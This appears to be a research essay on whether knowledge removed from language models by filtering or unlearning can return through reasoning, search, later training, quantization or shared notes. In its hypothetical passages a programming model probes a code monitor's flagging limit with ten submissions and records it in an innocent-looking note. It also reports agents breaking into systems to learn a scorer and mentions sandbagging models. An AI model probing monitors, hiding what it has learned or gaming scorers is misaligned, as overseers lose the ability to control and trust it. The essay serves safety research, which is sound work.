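Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It is considerably more capable than GPT-1900. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, it correctly explained and dated 34.5% of events before its cutoff.

But some later knowledge got in. When the developers asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from modern books misdated in a catalogue, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old texts decades later.

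Luo and colleagues had the same trouble with TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that began before 1913 and kept publishing. The catalogue dated every volume by the first issue, so later ones passed the filter. Overall the leaks were small. On questions about events after the cutoff, talkie gave correct information less than 1% of the time even by the relaxed standard. But that figure probably understates how much knowledge of later events is in the weights, since talkie also failed on nearly half the events it was supposed to know about.

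Publication date is about the simplest criterion a filter could use. Filtering out virology is harder because the developer has to judge what each passage means.

Leaks also make a model's predictions hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. But it also listed tension between China and Japan as a possible cause of war, which might be a good inference from the newspapers of 1930 or a trace of something written later. Talkie had learned details of the war and still rated it unlikely, so its answers are a poor guide to what its weights contain.

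Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no results from such a test. Their closest experiment was in programming, which no text from before 1931 could have taught. They put several example Python programs in the prompt and asked for new ones, giving each model 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on web text, and their correct answers were either single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive answer, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

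Levine and colleagues see this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. That may be right, but the model only had to change one character, and it had 100 chances. The vintage models improved slowly as the researchers trained them with more computing power.

### What small models can show about large ones

If a small model with a clean cutoff rediscovered something important, a larger one could presumably do it too, but a small model's failure shows much less. Talkie performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on a test of everyday inference and somewhat better on school science, so its failure to rediscover something would be weak evidence that 2026 systems could not.

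Part of this weakness comes from the old text, not the models' size. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and computing power. The twin did better on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 eliminated about half of its advantage. Scanned books also contain many transcription errors. In controlled tests, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

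Researchers can fix bad transcriptions of old text but can't produce more of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Matching a frontier model would require another source of ability, such as extensive practice at reasoning on problems that reveal nothing about later science.

Telling a modern model to reason as if it were 1911 would take far fewer resources, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this doesn't reliably keep out later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. A modern model that "derives" general relativity under such an instruction already knows the theory it is supposed to reach.

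### Removing a result to see whether it returns

Yang proposes removing a result from modern models and testing whether they can derive it again. Yang wants to find out whether AI systems discover things or only recombine what they have read, but the same experiment would show how well models can recover removed knowledge by reasoning.

The researcher first chooses a result and lists its forget-closure, then removes everything on the list from the model and checks that it is gone, using indirect questions, measurements of the model's internal activity and a little retraining. The researcher then gives the model a set of axioms and tools and asks for the result in a form that a computer can verify. Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem, whose proof could be checked by software, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. The researcher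 would run the model's version of the algorithm on hidden test cases to see whether it worked, and time it to see whether it was fast.

This is a position paper and reports no experiments. It also leaves a problem with the forget-closure unresolved. If the closure contained everything from which the result could be reconstructed, it would contain the axioms, and rederivation would be impossible. Deep unlearning, as Wu and colleagues define it, aims to make rederivation impossible. Yang keeps the axioms, so the researcher has to decide which steps between the axioms and the result to remove. The test is easy if the researcher removes only the final statement and very hard if they remove a whole field of mathematics.

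Success would be hard to interpret with today's methods, because unlearned models often retain knowledge they seem to have lost. A model that produced the theorem after an hour of reasoning might have proved it or might have recalled it. Yang's checks are meant to rule out recall. But Łucki and colleagues found almost no trace of the answers in the activations of one model, which then recovered them after five training examples, so only the retraining check would have detected that the knowledge was still there.

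A model's failure to rederive a removed theorem could also be misleading, because unlearning damages nearby knowledge and might have made the model worse at mathematics generally. A researcher could check for this by testing the same model on theorems of similar difficulty that were not removed.

### New discoveries as evidence

A new result also tests reasoning without any unlearning, because no training document could have contained it. AI systems have begun to contribute such results. In a February roundup of AI in science, Anthropic (2026) describes a model that found a simpler formula for an amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely a given particle interaction is. Physicists had chosen the problem, and their main finding, that the amplitude isn't zero, didn't depend on the simpler formula. They published the work as a preprint, before peer review, and reported that the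 same approach had already worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Anthropic also reports that mathematicians had built a test for leading models from problems kept out of the models' training data.

Like the theorem, the new formula was derivable, and the model computed it from known physics alone. If a system can find simple formulas that no person had found, it can probably also recover many known formulas that a developer has deleted. I see no comparable reason to expect it to recover a deleted measurement.

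Discoveries are also a biased sample, because people hear about the problems on which a model succeeded, and researchers can switch to another problem when they make no progress on one. A system trying to recover a particular piece of knowledge can't switch. But people have already found that knowledge once, so finding it is at least possible.

### Roger's list

Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author, argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that removing knowledge could make early, very capable AI systems safer even if they can rederive some of it. He sorts the knowledge worth removing by how hard it would be to rediscover.

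He thinks biology, especially virology, would be very hard to rediscover from scratch, even for a system that is good at reasoning that people can't observe. He thinks the same of most facts about the system's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it and what is happening in international politics.

An AI system could probably rediscover a second group of ideas with enough thinking time. These include ways a misaligned AI could gain power, the idea that such an AI might pretend to share its developers' aims, known types of software vulnerability, persuasion methods, and jailbreaks. Roger would still remove this knowledge from systems that don't need it for their work, because current models do much of their reasoning in writing. A system that had to reinvent the idea of deceiving its developers would probably leave a record that a monitor could catch.

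Much of virology consists of contingent facts about particular organisms, and the filtered protein models of Maiwald and colleagues learned only part of it from general principles. But those models couldn't reason about what they lacked. Removing all knowledge of biology would do too much harm to a system that designs vaccines, but little to a programming model.

I think facts about the system's situation are less secure. Roger is right that a system can't deduce the name of its company's chief executive "from scratch", but a working system usually has clues. If a model knows of 32 organisations that could have built it, identifying the right one takes only five bits of information, which a single email address in a code comment could supply.

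The argument about written reasoning depends on how much a model can infer without it. Connecting the Dots showed that models can infer a city or a simple function during training without writing out their reasoning. They did badly when they had to combine such inferences, and planning a deception would require combining many. This supports Roger's position for the models tested so far. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that larger models may do better, although Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

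A removal can also leave clues about what it removed. In the discussion below Roger's post, one commenter imagines cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model and leaving a hole of exactly the right shape, which a little training could fill. A reply considers replacing every fact about the books with its opposite. Anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by swapping the answers back, so the developer would have hidden only a single bit of information, however many facts had been changed.

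Roger doubts that small experiments can show whether filtering will work. A filter has to remove enough that a large model can't guess the missing facts, and tests on smaller models won't fully predict whether it has, so a developer may have to get the filter right on the first large training run. He also accepts that removal can't stop a system from rediscovering knowledge or learning it from its prompt. He expects more knowledge to become recoverable in these ways as systems improve, and he accepts that the approach won't work for radically superintelligent ones.

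Greater intelligence would help a system choose better questions, but guessing the random key would still take $2^{39}$ tries on average. Suppose the company's monitor flags any change to the code longer than some limit between 1 and 1,024 lines. The programming model can't deduce the limit. But if it submits a change of 512 lines and learns whether the monitor flagged it, it rules out about half the possibilities, and ten well-chosen submissions are enough to find the exact number. The company could make this much harder by not telling the model which changes the monitor flagged.

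## Whether systems notice gaps in their knowledge and act to fill them

The programming model could find the monitor's limit with ten well-chosen submissions, but it has no reason to make them unless it suspects that a limit exists. Noticing and filling a gap like this involves four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

1. It can be uncertain about one answer, such as the year in which someone first isolated a particular virus.
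2. It can recognise that a whole topic is missing, and so expect to do badly on any question about viruses.
3. It can infer that somebody removed the topic on purpose, and that the topic wasn't merely rare in its training data.
4. It can act to get the knowledge, by searching, asking or experimenting.

Evidence that a system has one of these abilities isn't evidence that it has the next. A student can be unsure of a date without suspecting that the school removed a chapter from the textbook.

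### Uncertainty about a single answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task and were poorly calibrated there. The predicted probability of knowing the answer rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, which suggests that an agent could tell when a search had found something useful.

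Calibration has not simply improved with each new model since then. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored them with the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's stated confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, though newer models didn't always.

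Models seem to be much worse at judging what they can work out. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded problems that turned out to be badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, and it would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

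The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. That difference is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on related problems. The overconfidence may also be partly due to how the model chose the list, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to favor those it has overestimated.

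A system would need this kind of estimate to decide whether to try rederiving removed knowledge. An overconfident system would try too often, which would waste effort but wouldn't prevent it from recovering the knowledge.

A model's wording reveals little about its uncertainty when nobody asks for a probability. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. Some questions didn't specify what they were referring to. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but of the 471 times they attempted an answer, they first mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption only 27 times.

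Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead of admitting ignorance because training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing is the better choice unless a wrong answer loses at least a third of a point. A model that rarely admits ignorance may therefore still have some internal sign of it.

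### Whether confidence falls when knowledge goes

A model could be confident that it knows the capital of France because it has learned the answer, or because it has learned that questions about capitals are usually easy. If a developer removed the answer, a model that was confident for the second reason would stay confident and wouldn't notice the loss.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, looked for this problem in versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One method uses the probability the model gives to its most probable answer. For Marin 8B, an open model, this method scored 0.886 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, while a method trained on the versions being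 tested scored 0.890. On questions that one version got right and another got wrong, the first method scored 0.760 and the trained method 0.825.

Even the 0.760 may overstate how well confidence tracks particular facts. Later versions are usually right more often, so a general rise in confidence would be enough to produce a good score. On another set of quiz questions, assuming that the later version was right scored 0.783 for the same model.

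Those models were mostly gaining knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had gone through unlearning, using WMDP's biology questions without the answer options. It measured how often a model declined to answer or said it was uncertain, and how often it did so again when asked the same question.

| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
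| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| After RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| After RMU and training to answer "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| After RMU and ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU made the model worse at the subject but no more likely to admit ignorance. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks, one RMU model made up a description. Training the model to answer "I don't know" produced many more admissions, but the model abandoned most of them when questioned again. Gu and colleagues developed ReVa to make these admissions more stable. It replaces RMU's random direction with the direction the model's activations take when it declines to answer.

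Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more aware of its ignorance than it is. After unlearning with NPO and similar methods, models often chose "I don't know" when it was added as a fifth option. They chose the fifth option about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California.

These models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Training a model to decline questions about a subject, as methods like ReVa do, is more honest toward its users, but it also gives the model a consistent sign of which subject it lacks knowledge of.

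### Recognising a missing topic

To recognise that a topic is missing, a system has to connect its failures on separate questions. Suppose it gives itself a 60% chance on each of ten virology questions, then learns that all ten answers were wrong. If its estimates were right and the failures independent, the chance would be $0.4^{10}$, about 1 in 10,000. The system therefore has good reason to think it lacks something the questions have in common. Overconfidence makes the result more surprising, so it doesn't hide the gap once the system gets feedback.

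A working system often gets feedback of this kind, because programs fail their tests and users complain. But it may get feedback on each failure in a separate conversation, so it can't see the pattern across them.

To notice a gap without feedback, a system would need some internal sign that the subject is unfamiliar. A simple classifier could detect such a sign in the models that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data, but that doesn't show that the models can use it themselves. It is also unclear whether models can use the traces that unlearning leaves.

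### The traces that unlearning leaves

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell from a model's responses whether it had gone through unlearning. They collected responses from four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, before and after unlearning with RMU or NPO, and labelled each response by the version that produced it. They then tested the classifiers on responses to new prompts.

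Prompts on the removed subject made this easy. A classifier that read only the text was right 91% of the time for Zephyr-7B after RMU. The RMU version of Yi-34B answered a question about plague with a string of disconnected words.

On unrelated prompts, the same kind of classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, close to guessing, and 96% of the time for Yi-34B. With NPO, it was right 99–100% of the time even for Zephyr-7B, because NPO degraded the model's answers on every subject. Classifiers that read activations were almost perfect in all these cases.

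The classifiers were trained on labelled examples from both versions of the model, and the model itself has no such examples. What they learned also depended on which model they were trained on. A classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right only 49–58% of the time on the other three models, although classifiers trained on those three transferred better.

Someone with access to the original model can learn what the training was about as well as that it took place. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of a finetuned model and its original on the opening words of random web pages. An agent based on GPT-5 that was given the results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the finetuning than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed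 most of the traces.

That agent was itself a language model, so a capable system could perhaps study its own traces if it had both sets of weights and could run them. Deployed systems don't normally have that access. But a system can also learn something from reading its earlier output, which stays in its prompt. If Yi-34B were better at judging text, it could see that its answer on plague was nonsense without inspecting its activations.

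### Whether a model can read its own traces

In this research, introspection means that a model reports something about its internal state without inferring it from its own output. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. For example, Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for text in capital letters, then added the difference to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injected concept.

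Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". A model might be able to detect RMU's effect on its activations in the same way, but RMU's random direction doesn't correspond to any concept, so the model could at most report that something was odd.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight smaller models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) in some runs but not in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. They showed no ability to detect the alterations. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

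However, the change was detectable from the activations. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated its strength, a simple classifier detected it with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model finetuned to report such changes was nearly perfect. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence in it when he had altered its activations.

Training seems to give models much of the self-knowledge they otherwise lack. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light finetuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injected concepts without false alarms. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), researchers finetuned thousands of copies of a model on different hidden topics. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy name its topic. On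 new copies, the answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.2 when the researchers simply asked. However, an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for getting a model to describe news stories it had learned.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of training examples. With their adapter, a 14-billion-parameter model correctly described its implanted behaviour 77% of the time on behaviours held out from the adapter's training. Without it, models of every size they compared did so less than 10% of the time.

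One of their tests comes fairly close to unlearning. It used two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. The adapter made these models report something like sandbagging in 33% of responses, compared with 16% for models with other hidden flaws. An unlearned model also has an ability that training has suppressed, so a similar adapter might detect it.

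These experiments added or altered something, rather than removing a subject and asking the model what it no longer knew. They suggest that a model wouldn't ordinarily notice it had gone through unlearning, but that modest training could change this. Developers have good reason to do this training, because a model that can describe its own flaws is easier to audit. But the same ability could help the model detect what the developer has suppressed.

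### What a filtered gap would look like

Filtering shouldn't leave traces of this kind, because the developer hasn't suppressed anything and no earlier version of the model knew the subject. To the model, the gap should resemble its ignorance of any subject that was rare in its training data. This is an inference from how filtering works, not an experimental result.

A filtered model could still infer the removal from what it knows about the world. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its developer filtered out a given subject, and that filtering would leave a gap 90% of the time. Suppose also that without filtering, a model this good at neighbouring subjects would have such a gap only 2% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, but they give

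$$P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{gap})=\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.02}\approx 0.70.$$

If the subject were so obscure that half of unfiltered models would have the gap, the probability would be about 9%.

A gap is therefore more conspicuous when the subject is well known. A model that is excellent at immunology and cell biology but very poor at virology has reason to suspect that the gap is deliberate, especially if its training data included papers about data filtering. The programming model has less reason to suspect this, because a model would have details of a private company's monitoring only if someone had supplied them.

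### How an agent gets what it lacks

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. To look something up, the model writes a search query in a fixed format. The software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

Suppose the programming model submits code and gets back an error message it doesn't recognise. It can search the company's documents for the message without knowing which subject it is missing. The first result might mention a rule about the size of changes, and searching for that rule might lead to a page about the monitor. The model would then have learned about the monitoring without recognising that a topic was missing or that somebody had removed it. Weak introspection therefore offers little protection when a system has a search tool and its work keeps running into the gap.

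Poor calibration may do a little more to keep a system ignorant. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, and a search uses up 1 point and finds the right answer 90% of the time. Searching is then worth 8 points on average, while relying on an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $10p$. The system should search whenever $p$ is below 80%. The average estimate of 62% in the study by Khaitan and colleagues was far too high, but it would still have justified a search. A system that put its chance of being right at 90% would go ahead with its wrong answer and look for a better one only after the error had caused trouble.

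Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use that name for the return of removed knowledge through the prompt. In their example, a developer makes a model forget tigers. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, and it needs the last two to understand zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols, if $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the removed material, then

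$$M(\hat X)\approx \hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X).$$

Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this, because a definition would also work on a model that had never read about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but their argument fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models could use a biology abstract in the prompt. A definition is enough for tigers because the model already knows the concepts it combines. The argument is weaker for a subject like virology, which contains many facts that somebody would have to supply.

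Shumailov and colleagues consider a user who deliberately puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. An agent with a search engine can find that knowledge even if no user supplies it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, though they expect such filters to be imperfect. They warn that a refusal can show a malicious user which information is worth pursuing. A blocked search could give an agent the same clue.

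### Searching for a task and searching for the gap

An agent that looks up an error message is trying to finish its work, so it will probably stop when the code passes, having learned only a few facts about the monitor. An agent curious about the gap itself would look for the missing information even when no task required it, and might then ask why it was missing.

Convergent accuracy mainly predicts that systems will look for information that helps with their tasks. A marketing model would look into virology only if it were curious or had a goal that extended beyond its assigned tasks.

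An experiment could test whether models seek missing knowledge only when a task requires it. Researchers could filter a subject out of a model's training data, then give the model a search tool and two sets of tasks, one that requires the subject and one that doesn't, without mentioning the subject in either. If the model searched for the subject during the second set, that would suggest it had some reason other than the task. The studies of calibration and introspection don't measure this because they record what models report when asked. The clarifying questions in *Wrong with Confidence* are closer to unprompted information-seeking, but the models asked them to answer a user.

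METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into an outside company's systems during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. An agent trying to score well has an obvious use for that information, even if it isn't curious. How people score or check an AI system's work is relevant to nearly every task it does, so a developer who withholds this information can't assume the system has no use for it.

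## How learning after deployment can restore removed knowledge

Continual learning means updating a system's weights or lasting memory after deployment. An agent that finds out how its work is scored keeps that knowledge after the session only through continual learning. Continual learning can also restore removed knowledge that the system never looked for.

### How a released system changes

| Route | What changes | Use in late 2026 |
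|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further on newer text | Weights | Routine, usually released as a new version |
| A customer finetunes the model on its own data | Weights of that customer's copy | Common with open models, and some companies sell it as a service |
| Online reinforcement learning: the developer scores the model's work on live tasks and trains it on the scores | Weights | Developers use reinforcement learning heavily before release, but publish little about how often they update a released model from live use |
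| The model writes its own training data | Weights | Developers often train on model-written text, but models that update themselves after release are mostly research projects |
| The system saves notes or past conversations and reads them later | Only the context | Common in chatbots and coding agents |

Removed knowledge can return to the weights through any of the first four routes if the new training data covers the subject. The programming model can also learn from scores what the monitor flags, without any text on the subject, much as it could from the company's rejections.

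### Knowledge that returns with unrelated training

Finetuning a model on unrelated data can restore knowledge that unlearning had removed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, started with a Zephyr-7B model that scored 32% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. They finetuned copies of it on six ordinary tasks, including school maths, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. During this finetuning, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 58%, compared with 63% for a model that had not undergone unlearning. The finetuning therefore undid about five sixths of RMU's effect on accuracy.

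NPO held up better on the same questions, with accuracy rising from 48% to 53%, but it had removed less to begin with. It did much worse when the goal was to stop a model from reproducing BBC news articles word for word. NPO cut the model's score for this from 58.4 to 2.5, and finetuning on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to brought it back to 57.3.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, used four unlearning methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about real people, until it scored zero on multiple-choice questions about them. They then finetuned it on 1,000 general instructions. Under the training settings that restored the most accuracy, its score rose to between 8% and 33%, depending on the unlearning method. Part of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. A model that had only lost the facts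 would guess some answers correctly, so a score of zero suggests that the model was avoiding the right answers, and finetuning may have stopped this.

In another test, they took a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors and trained it on news classification for 891 steps. Its score on those facts rose only from 19.3 to 22.2, compared with 92 for a similar model before unlearning. How much knowledge returns depends on the unlearning method and the new data, so a developer can't assume that little will return.

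A developer may even restore the removed knowledge while repairing damage from unlearning. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became worse at answering questions after unlearning. Finetuning it on a large set of general instructions restored its general ability and also its knowledge of the news articles it was supposed to have forgotten.

Finetuning on related text can be very effective at restoring removed knowledge, even when the text doesn't contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this using public articles related to 15 WMDP questions. The researchers had a GPT model write general paragraphs from the articles, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. They then finetuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on these paragraphs and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 70 questions.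 The original model's average grade was 5.9. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered it to 1.7, and the finetuning raised it back to 5.2.

Hu and colleagues also made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then finetuned it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence naming Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before the finetuning and gave Hermione's name after it. More finetuning didn't always recover more knowledge. In a similar test with invented authors, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of finetuning.

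Whether later training restores removed knowledge can depend on the sentence structure of the new text as well as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training an unlearned model on text structured like the forgotten text moves its weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten text itself. A filter that checks new training text only for the removed subject would miss similarly structured text about other subjects.

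### Repeated removals

When a developer removes subjects one at a time, later removals may undo earlier ones. *ICU-Bench* (2026) made 100 successive removals from models that handle both text and images, and repeatedly tested the models on the material removed first. Under several methods, accuracy on that material fell and later rebounded. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators, where a training image that had seemed forgotten became recoverable after later removals.

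Earlier removals have held up better in shorter sequences. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, in a sequence of five removals, later ones only mildly affected earlier ones. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) removed one batch of five subjects from a language model and then another, and found no measurable return of the first. But two batches are a weak test of years of updates, and most of the longer tests used models that generate or interpret images.

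### Compressing the weights

Unlearning can also come undone without any training at all. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which is called quantization. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

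where $N$ is the number of bits for each weight and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning changes one of these weights from 3 to 4. With 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so it survives. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding steps, a change of 1 has a 4% chance of surviving with 4 bits and a 64% chance with 8.

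Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little, because larger changes would harm its other abilities. The peak learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is at most 0.00001 in three common unlearning benchmarks. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a peak rate 30 times higher. The changes from unlearning are so small that rounding the weights to 4 bits gives most of them the same value they would have had without unlearning.

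The researchers tested this on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that tried to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. When the researchers used gradient ascent without this protection, the targeted knowledge stayed removed after 4-bit quantization, but the method had also destroyed knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

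For comparison, Zhang and colleagues quantized a model trained without the Harry Potter text. Its score for reproducing the books was 14.3 before quantization and 13.6 after. Quantization can bring a model back toward its earlier weights, but it can't supply text the model never learned.

Newer unlearning methods are more resistant to quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the model's score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but restored no knowledge of the books. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after 4-bit or 8-bit quantization, though the 4-bit version somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that owes much of its resistance to changing only about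 0.1% of the weights.

Better methods therefore seem able to mostly fix the quantization problem, but further training is harder to withstand. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model did not regain its removed knowledge through quantization, jailbreaks or hints in its prompt, but it did when the researchers trained it again.

### Training data that the model writes

A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover, so it has to learn the subject from new text, possibly text it writes itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. A program then finetunes the model on that list, which the researchers call a self-edit. They trained the model to write better self-edits by rewarding those that most improved its answers to questions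 about the passage when the passage was not in the prompt.

| What the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so a single document on a removed subject may do little harm in ordinary retraining. Rewriting the same document as a list of implications made it much easier to learn. After training on self-edits for 200 passages together, the model still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly.

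Self-edits could also make rederived knowledge permanent, because they can contain conclusions that aren't in the source document. If a model works out a removed fact from harmless papers and includes it in a self-edit, the next update trains the model on that fact. A filter that checked only the papers would miss it, so the developer would also have to filter the self-edits.

In SEAL, the researchers chose every passage and supplied the questions used for the rewards, so it does not show a model choosing to recover missing knowledge. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including one that gathers new data. In practice, both studies let the model produce only training data and settings for the update.

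SEAL's models also gradually forgot earlier passages as they learned new ones, so removed knowledge that returns in one update could fade again in later ones. The same forgetting may help explain why unrelated training undoes unlearning, since the model learned to suppress the subject recently and can lose that behavior too.

### Notes that outlast a session

A note changes only what a system reads, so it can supply missing knowledge equally well to unlearned and filtered models. Deleting the note removes the knowledge again, unless the developer has trained on sessions in which the model used the note.

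Notes matter more when many copies of a system share them. Suppose, for illustration, that each task has a 0.01% chance of leading a copy to some removed fact, and the copies complete 30,000 independent tasks a day. There is then about a 95% chance that at least one copy finds the fact on a given day. If that copy writes it in a shared file, all the others have it too. A low rate of discovery per task therefore does little to keep a widely used system with shared memory ignorant of the fact.

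A note can be useful without mentioning the subject. After its ten submissions, the programming model might write "keep each change under 600 lines". A person checking the file for references to monitoring would probably mistake this for ordinary advice about tidy code.

### How much new text a filtered model might meet

Suppose a developer keeps training a filtered model on 1 billion tokens of new text a day, and 0.1% of that text is about the removed subject. The model then trains on 1 million relevant tokens a day, or 300 million in 300 days. That is about as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempt to retrain a filtered model.

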